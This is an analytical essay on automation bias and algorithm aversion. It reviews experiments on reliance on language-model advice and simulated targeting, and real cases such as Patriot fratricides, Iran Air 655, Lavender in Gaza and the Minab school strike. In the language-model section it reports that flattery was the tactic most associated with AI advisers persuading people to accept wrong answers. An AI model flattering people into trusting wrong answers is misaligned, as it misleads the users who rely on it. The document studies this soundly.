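The rule leaves out the important information that the bookkeeper gains by checking. She needs to know if the error rate has risen, and she may not find out if she never checks. An occasional check on an ordinary invoice can therefore be worthwhile even when the formula gives the opposite result.

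The rule also makes poor checking self-perpetuating. If the bookkeeper is so out of practice that she catches only 10 percent of errors, checking an invoice in the new format is worth just $1, and she might reasonably stop. Gan and Gan's model includes a similar loss of skill, which managers allow because the machine is good. If an error could kill somebody, however, the harm is so great that under the rule even a very reliable machine is worth checking, provided the check has a real chance of catching the error.

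### Persuasive answers from language models

Language models answer almost any question immediately and confidently, which makes it very tempting not to check their answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how this affects people's judgement. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer.

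In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people with access. In another, where the advice appeared unprompted, the figures were 35 and 1 percent. Participants with access were also more confident and less accurate. In an experiment with 812 people, access to the model reduced correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

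Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. When they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with access to the model asked for its advice on 4.93 of the six questions, down from 5.44, and answered 17 percent correctly, up from 10 percent. But they still did worse than people with the same incentives and no AI, who answered 33 percent correctly.

People can learn that a model is unreliable if they find out when it has been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability and then discussed five of them with an adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an always-correct model 67 percent of the time and an always-incorrect one 21 percent of the time. Without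 this feedback, they trusted the always-incorrect model 48 percent of the time and the always-correct model no more often, at 38 percent.

People's reliance on language models started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In one experiment, participants trusted language models 83 percent of the time and other people 65 percent. Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people find hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so the participants had little knowledge to use in judging the model's arguments. An engineer discussing a familiar bridge design might be much harder to mislead.

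The conversations persuaded people far more than simply stating the answer did, and Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Written explanations can have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A fluent explanation gives readers a reason to accept an answer but no independent way to test it. Errors are easier to catch when readers can open a source or see a contradiction.

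*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI adviser that was right 75 percent of the time. People followed 67.8 percent of its correct advice when the advice was presented in the plainest way and 77.4 percent when it was presented in the richest way, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. The richer presentation made people follow the advice more often without making them better at telling when it was wrong, so in Lee and See's terms it raised their trust but not the resolution of that trust.

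### When people trust machines too little

The same experiment is also evidence of under-reliance. Across all conditions, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7 percent. They were correct in at most 63.9 percent of trials, a figure that assumes every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer. They would have reached 75 percent by always following the AI's advice.

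Such algorithm aversion can persist even when people have evidence that the machine is more reliable. Seeing the machine make a mistake often triggers it. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in a statistical forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. If software is right 90 percent of the time and its user is right 80 percent of the time, a user who gives up the software after one bad error doubles their error rate.

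But losing trust after an error isn't always aversion. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who stopped believing the always-wrong model were responding sensibly to what they had seen. Before describing a rejection as aversion, a researcher has to show that the machine was still better than the alternative.

Moral stakes also seem to affect how much people trust machines. In a series of 2018 studies, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, partly because they think machines can't fully think or feel. The studies mostly measured opinions about who ought to decide, and someone who objects to a machine making medical decisions could still accept its recommendation at the end of a long shift.

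Aversion and overtrust can exist in the same workplace. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, notes that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them. Experience probably explains some of the difference. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. People learn to ignore an alarm that is often false, but they have no reason to doubt a machine when it fails silently.

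### Is "automation bias" only a label for bad luck?

A sceptic could say that people call reasonable deference "automation bias" once it has turned out badly. Even a good machine is sometimes wrong, so anyone who follows it will sometimes make an error, and investigators mostly study the errors. Kahn gives an example of deference that is clearly right. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. If the computer failed, a pilot would still have been right to follow this instruction, but might look complacent in the accident report.

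The objection is fairly strong against some of the research on language models. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments had little way to discover that the model was always wrong unless they got feedback, and when they did, they adjusted. Marcoccia and colleagues tried to exclude reasonable deference by making the advice wrong, but that only ensured that deferring didn't help. The participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail. Stronger models answered most of the sample questions correctly much of the time, so someone who had used them could reasonably have expected good advice. The participants' average confidence of about 76 out of 100 might reflect a belief that the AI was right three times in four.

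Skitka's flight experiment is much harder to explain away. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not, and reading a gauge took no expertise. Saving attention for the joystick doesn't seem to explain why they ignored the gauges, because students with the aid didn't follow the target significantly better than the others. They also didn't find the task easier or report making less effort. Ignoring the gauges seems to have gained them very little, although they were taking part for course credit and had almost nothing to lose.

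The effect of money in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments fits both views. People got more answers right when they had money at stake, even though the advice was the same, so some of their earlier reliance had been careless. But the checking rule also predicts that people will take more care when mistakes have worse consequences.

A single error therefore can't show that someone overtrusted a machine. An investigator would learn more from how the person used it before the accident, especially whether they checked it more often in unfamiliar conditions or when more was at stake. The records would show a burst of checks by the rational bookkeeper when the new invoices arrived, but not by the complacent one.

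## Do people overtrust machines when the decision is whether to kill?

The students in Skitka's flight experiment had almost nothing to lose by ignoring their gauges. People who might kill someone have far more reason to check a machine's output. Five recent studies tested whether they do, using simulated decisions about whom to attack.

Studies have produced conflicting results. American students and online volunteers usually changed their answer when a robot disagreed with them, although its advice was random. Military participants were less easily influenced. West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as young civilians. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from software than from human officers. Australian cadets made much the same choices whether the software's labels were right, wrong or missing.

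Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured, and part from whether participants could see the evidence for themselves.

### Random advice from a robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. Alan Wagner, a co-author, also worked on the Georgia Tech experiment with the smoke-filled corridor.

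Participants flew a simulated armed drone over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick marked a place with enemy fighters, and a tilde marked one with civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed. They answered again, the robot commented again, and they chose whether to fire a missile.

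The robot disagreed with participants in half of the trials, regardless of who was right. When it introduced itself, it said it could process such images but might make mistakes. The researchers never told participants whether their answers were correct. Before the trials, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing real enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing wasn't a safe choice.

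Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and again with 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
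| Final choices to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-size humanoid had no more influence than a projection of it on a screen. Online, participants reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when the contrary answer came from an animated humanoid and 65.1 percent when it came as text from a box with cameras. The 65.1 percent figure is more useful here because military software looks more like the box.

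### What the "two-thirds" counts

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports that "about two-thirds of people" let a robot change their minds, but the paper's figure of 67.3 percent is the share of decisions that the online adults reversed after the robot disagreed. Each participant faced six disagreements, so the figure could mean that everyone gave way about four times in six, or that two-thirds of them always gave way and the rest never did. The share of people who gave way at least once can't be lower than 67.3 percent and is probably a good deal higher.

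The press release also reports that accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. In the paper, that drop applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, almost everyone kept their first answer, so accuracy hardly changed. Across all trials, accuracy therefore fell from 72 to roughly 63 percent among the students and from 65 to roughly 53 percent among the online adults.

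Accuracy fell because people who are usually right have more to lose by switching than to gain. Take 100 trials in which the robot disagrees with students who are right 72 percent of the time. With only two possible answers, the robot is wrong in 72 of those trials and right in 28. If the students reverse 58 percent of their answers without regard to which are right, they spoil 42 correct answers and mend 16 wrong ones, which leaves 46 correct. In general, if p is the accuracy of the first answers and r is the share that people reverse, then

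accuracy afterwards = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

When r is one half, the result is 50 percent whatever p is, so someone who gives way to random disagreement half the time does no better than a coin toss. Someone who is usually right but gives way more than half the time does worse than a coin toss.

The students got 54 percent of answers right, compared with the 46 percent the formula predicts, because they reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. The paper reports that the online adults were also more likely to reverse wrong answers, which should have put them above the formula's 45 percent, but they scored 41.3 percent. These figures are consistent only if the adults' first answers happened to be better than usual in the trials where the robot disagreed.

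### Was it unreasonable to listen to the robot?

The participants relied on the robot more than was warranted, but it is less clear whether they could have known this. They found the task hard, and their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Someone who believed those ratings should side with the robot in every disagreement, so reversing two-thirds of the time was, if anything, less than the ratings would justify.

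Participants had little basis for this belief beyond the robot's manner and its description of itself. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty from the way it kept disagreeing, but I doubt many could have.

A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would still have disagreed with the students in about four of 12 trials, and this one disagreed in six.

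Two other results make the experiment a little less alarming. Participants who reversed an answer had initially been less confident in it than those who kept theirs (among the students, 49 out of 100 versus 66). Participants were also more willing to change "enemies" to "civilians" than the reverse, so the robot could more easily dissuade them from a strike than persuade them to make one.

Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend the task to resemble real target identification. Their results are good evidence that people who can't check a fact will often abandon a correct answer when a machine they know nothing about gives a different one, but much weaker evidence about officers who have the photographs in front of them.

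### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from a few features of their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

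In most rounds, participants then received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the lowest scores switched their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent for the highest scores. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, novices are wary of AI, people who know a little about it rely on it too much, and people who know it well use it about as much as they should.

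That may be right, but the curve plots switching, and switching isn't always a mistake, since half of the advice was good. A group that switches 25 percent of the time could be correcting more errors than a group that switches 16 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

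The top end of the curve also depends on relatively few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The study did not assign people different levels of AI knowledge, so those who knew more may also have differed in other ways, and the results are no reason to think that a short course on AI would make a soldier more gullible.

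Participants switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training, so they didn't simply prefer machines to people.

The participants also did barely better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five rounds. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Taking advice is sensible for someone who has just learned that they can't tell the aircraft apart.

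### West Point cadets and young civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked at mistakes as well as switching, and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

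| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which participants switched to follow wrong AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of trials in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials that the researchers class as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The third and fourth rows both show how often people followed wrong advice, but they use different denominators. The advice was right in about half of the counted trials, so dividing by all of them makes the mistake look about half as common as it was when it could occur. The estimates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians include only trials with wrong advice, and they adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They better show how often a cadet or a civilian would follow a wrong recommendation. With either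 denominator, the cadets' rate is less than half the civilians' rate.

Even the higher figures understate how persuasive the AI was, because some participants had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI and had no reason to switch. The most important measure is how often people abandoned a correct answer. If first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice (77 percent for cadets and 52 percent for civilians), the rates would be about 11 percent for cadets and 35 percent for civilians. These are rough estimates because the practice rounds had no time limit.

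The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were equally prone to reject correct advice, and that both groups did so far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But if the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, 229 rejections would mean the cadets turned down correct advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes everyone who received correct advice and didn't switch, and most of those cadets were probably right already, so they weren't rejecting the advice. The near-identical rates of 44 and 45 percent are therefore poor evidence about aversion in either group. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

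It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They had more background in AI than the civilians, averaging 0.41 against 0.25, and West Point teaches its cadets about working with AI. Yet background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for who was a cadet. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, but practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice either. The cadets were volunteers from a single American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft takes no technical knowledge. But knowing when to doubt an AI might require such knowledge.

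The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in training, which suggests that they thought about what they were told. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets.

### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real system

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare*, which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

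*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information, and they found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that hardly anyone has tested the claim that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's targets, yet legal scholars have repeated it so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

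The complaint is fair, and the study is the best evidence so far against the claim, because its participants and software resemble the real ones. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, whereas overtrust means trusting software more than its reliability warrants. Suppose that 50 of every 100 recommendations are sound, and that officers approve 70 when they come from human analysts and 60 when they come from software. The officers are warier of the software, yet they still approve at least ten unsound strikes on its advice. Their extra wariness is a mistaken aversion only if the software is at least as reliable as the analysts.

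People may also approve a strike for reasons that have little to do with trust. A reader commenting on Schneier's post points out that, in the paper's tables, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. An officer who wants to attack may accept a recommendation from any source. Another reader wonders whether the personnel were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Shereshevsky himself calls the research "a single study with clear limitations".

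### Australian cadets who seemed to ignore the labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (*Australian Army Journal*), Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used film instead of photographs or reports. In their study, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

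Some clips had boxes and labels like those added by object-recognition software. Some of the labels were wrong, and the cadets had been warned that they might be. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led cadets to disregard the labels, or that people prefer what they can see for themselves.

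The cadets did not judge especially well by eye. If the statistical model is an ordinary logistic one, the published estimates for the first series imply that in the sharper footage, cadets made the right choice about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when he had a camera, meaning they usually shot him. Correct labels didn't noticeably reduce these frequent mistakes, which looks like harmful under-reliance on the software. Alternatively, the cadets may have recognised the camera and thought the man was hostile anyway, perhaps a spotter for the enemy. A label identifying the object could not have corrected that judgement of his intent.

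The experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of labels came closest to significance for the first series in blurrier footage, where cadets seem to have done worse without labels. That could be chance, but it would make sense if people rely on a machine when they can't see well.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Decision | Time and workload | What participants knew about the aid | Could they check its advice? |
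|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Whether to fire at a place that may hold civilians | Images lasted 0.65 seconds, with no limit on answering | It called itself fallible and had no track record | Only from memory |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Whether an aircraft is hostile | Seven or ten seconds, with no second task | It was well tested or still in training | Yes in easy rounds, partly in hard ones |
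| Kahn and colleagues | The same | The same, but the error rates come from easy rounds | The same | Yes |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether to approve a strike | Survey scenarios, away from combat | It copied a system in real use | Only against the information supplied |
| Dobos and colleagues | Whether to shoot an approaching stranger | Clips of about 20 seconds, with no second task | Its labels could be wrong | Yes, by watching |

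The factor in the last column probably matters most. People deferred most when the evidence was no longer on the screen and least when they could watch the stranger for themselves. Comparing studies is risky because they differ in many other ways, but the same pattern appears within individual studies. Holbrook's participants deferred when they were unsure. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers more often in harder rounds and when they had done badly during practice.

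If this is right, an analyst checking a label on a clear photograph of a tank is fairly safe from overtrust. An analyst checking a name that software has picked out from phone records is much closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, who had a verdict and little means of testing it. The Israeli result is a partial exception, because those participants had limited information and still held back. But they were asked to approve a killing, and refusing may have felt like the safe choice.

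High stakes make people fear one mistake more than another, rather than simply making them more sceptical. Participants who feared killing civilians were slow to believe a robot that called civilians enemies, and Israeli personnel doubted the software most when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. An air-defence crew has the opposite fear, because a missile they fail to shoot down may kill them, so the same caution could lead them to believe a false alarm. None of the five studies put participants in that position.

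Military experience may help too, since the three military groups all resisted the machine better than Holbrook's civilians. But only Kahn and colleagues gave soldiers and civilians the same test, and their two groups differed in several other ways. Also, most of the military participants whose rank is known were cadets, who had not yet used such software in a war.

Warnings had inconsistent effects. A warning may have led the Australians to disregard the labels, while Holbrook's participants heard the robot say it could be wrong and followed it anyway. A general warning doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt, so they may ignore either the warning or the machine.

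### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these studies used an unfamiliar machine for a few minutes. Holbrook's robot and the aircraft adviser were right only half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Targeting software that performed so badly would probably not stay in service for long. None of the studies tests the reliability paradox by giving people a long run of good advice and then a rare error.

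The studies also leave out omission errors, in which people overlook a threat because the machine didn't flag it. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the adviser always gave its opinion when it was available, so participants couldn't make this error. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Some of the Australian clips had no labels, but they didn't test what happens when software that usually marks armed men misses one. None of the five studies repeats Skitka's test of unannounced events using an attack as the event people might miss.

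Participants also had only one task, with no radio traffic to follow, no second screen and no commander waiting for an answer. Distraction is one of the main causes of overtrust in other settings, so military users may be less careful on duty than they were in these studies. No participant had to justify overruling the machine to a superior either, and having to do so could affect an officer's decision as much as their private opinion of the machine.

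The volume of decisions also differs from the experiments. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. An officer who reviewed all 50 in an eight-hour shift would judge a dozen in about two hours, as many as a participant judged in the whole of Holbrook's or Dobos's experiment. After 100 days the officer would have judged 5,000. Armies often don't find out who their strikes killed, so the officer would hear of few mistakes and could easily take that as a sign of a good record.

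## What has happened when armed forces relied on machine judgement?

No experiment can reproduce a battle in which the targets are real and operators may die if they hesitate. Five cases from real operations come closer to those conditions, although the record of each is incomplete. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft that their computers had mislabelled, and in 2026 a US analyst passed on a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that their system was tracking correctly. In Gaza and at Minab in Iran, commanders' decisions and old data seem to have mattered at least as much as trust in software.

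### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so the crew had reason to think it was heading for them. They shot it down, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot computers labelled a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

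The crew that fired on the Tornado knew very little beyond the label. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew sent the aircraft an electronic query, which a friendly transponder should answer with a code, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

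Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that Patriot crews in 2003 trusted the computer's classifications over contradicting human observations. The British findings on the Tornado suggest a more forgivable mistake. The Patriot crew had an alarming label from the computer, no response from the aircraft, and almost no evidence that the label was wrong.

The board also found that the computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, so an ordinary aircraft could match them. The crew had trained on generic threats and had not learned to spot false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

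The operating mode played a larger part in the loss of the Hornet. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a battery whose software was in automatic mode but whose launchers were on standby and couldn't fire. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and the battery fired automatically. On this account, the officer lost track of what the machine would do next, which is an automation surprise, rather than accepting a wrong recommendation.

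In 2005, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war in which Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board also criticised the electronic identification system, which had worked badly, and the weak links between batteries and the rest of the air-defence network.

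Hawley, the Army psychologist, placed most of the responsibility above the crews. In his account, tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither solved the problem nor trained operators to cope with it. Training consisted largely of drills, which taught crews the steps of an engagement but not how to judge whether the computer was right.

The crews overtrusted the machine, as the Army had taught them to. The training rested on the belief that good performance in one setting carries over to another. Patriot did well against ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight confirmed successes and one probable success in nine engagements. But hitting ballistic missiles is no evidence that the software can tell a missile from a friendly jet.

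### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its radar picked up an aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military jets. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the aircraft climbing steadily and received a type of transponder code used by civil aircraft.

The crew had several reasons to fear an attack. They were already in a gunfight, and they knew that Iran had F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas. A year earlier, missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS *Stark*. One operator on the *Vincennes* now reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. Others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers ordered radio warnings, got no answer and fired two missiles. The aircraft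 was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded and found that the airliner had never descended. Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the false reports to stress, fixation on the task and crew members who expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data. The military code probably came from a military plane on the ground at the airport, because an operator seems to have left the device that queries transponders pointed there.

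Later writers have drawn opposite lessons from the case. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. In *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer treats it as overtrust. In his account, the crew believed an on-screen symbol that marked the aircraft as an assumed enemy, even though the hard data indicated that it wasn't a fighter.

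Neither version fits the Navy's findings well. Aegis didn't identify the plane as an airliner. It gave the crew a height, a speed and a transponder code, which a person had to interpret. The findings also don't describe anyone overruling a correct verdict from the machine. The people who reported a descent apparently thought they were reading the machine's data. The large screens in the control room didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read changing numbers off a small display and work out whether they were going up or down. Fogarty recommended better displays.

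A reused track number may have made this worse. The *Vincennes* and a nearby ship had given the airliner different track numbers, and the network kept only one of them. The discarded number then went to a distant US Navy aircraft, which really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received information about that aircraft instead of the airliner. Fisher and Kingma (2001) use the shootdown as a case study in poor data quality, which probably describes it better than aversion or overtrust.

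The commander of the frigate USS *Sides*, which was tracking the same aircraft, had judged it to be no threat. So a person with similar equipment could read the situation correctly, at least from a ship outside the gunfight. The case best refutes the belief that a capable machine removes human error. Aegis was among the most advanced air-defence systems in the world, and its tracking was accurate, but the captain acted on what his crew told him.

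### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza, from 2023

The Israeli military has used two programs in Gaza known as Lavender and Gospel. Gospel recommends buildings to attack. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine*, which drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 Palestinians.

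The officers knew that the software made mistakes. By their account, the military checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that about nine in ten were right and then approved Lavender for wide use. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check would catch a woman using a fighter's old phone, but not a policeman whom the software had mistaken for a fighter.

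*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of personnel as a "rubber stamp" and links the errors to the high number of civilian deaths. That link is plausible, but nobody has published a count of the people who died because Lavender misidentified someone. Abraham's sources also said that the military often attacked men in their homes and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill a single junior militant. Under rules like those, even a list with no errors would have led to many civilian deaths.

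The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel but disputes this account of Lavender. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently. The denial mostly describes official procedure, which can differ from actual practice. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how typical their experience was. Talbert calls the reporting "politically contested".

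Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin in *The Washington Post*, conclude that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Abraham's sources had also said that the number of people marked depended on the threshold the military set, and that a looser definition of a militant brought in police and civil-defence workers. Lowering the threshold adds the least certain identifications to the list, so the error rate among the added names is higher than the average for the whole list. Suppose a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, of which 5 percent are wrong, and a looser one gives 37,000, of which 10 percent are wrong. The number of mistakes rises from 1,000 to 3,700,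 so 2,700 of the 17,000 added names, or about 16 percent, are wrong.

If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, they decided how many wrongly chosen people they were prepared to kill. That is a different failing from overtrust, and possibly a worse one. They overtrusted the software if they assumed that the result of one early check still held after they had loosened the definition. The public evidence doesn't settle whether they did.

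Talbert suggests that such a list can also shape decisions through what he calls the "triage trap", in which the software filters out other options before anyone reviews them. A reviewer who sees only a name and an "approve" button may never consider a different target or no strike at all. The trap differs from automation bias, in which an officer sees several options but gives the machine's choice too much weight.

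### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A US target database still listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, recommended the site.

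Signs that the building was a school had been available for years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an analysis by *The Washington Post*, reported that satellite pictures showed the building had gained separate entrances by early 2016, and that an outdoor play area appeared on Google Earth as early as 2017. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the most detailed account of how the US military missed this, published by the *Los Angeles Times*. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

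The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing information in. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. *The New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it came from about 2019, when the play area was already visible, so the age of the imagery alone can't explain the mistake. Someone may have had a usable picture and not looked at it closely.

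Counts of the dead from the strike on the Minab school differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of 123 children killed and a local prosecutor's total of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

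The US military seems to have established quickly that it was responsible for the strike. By 11 March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and a formal investigation was under way, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). KEYT reports that Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, received the findings in April, and that officials then wanted to examine failures going back years. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

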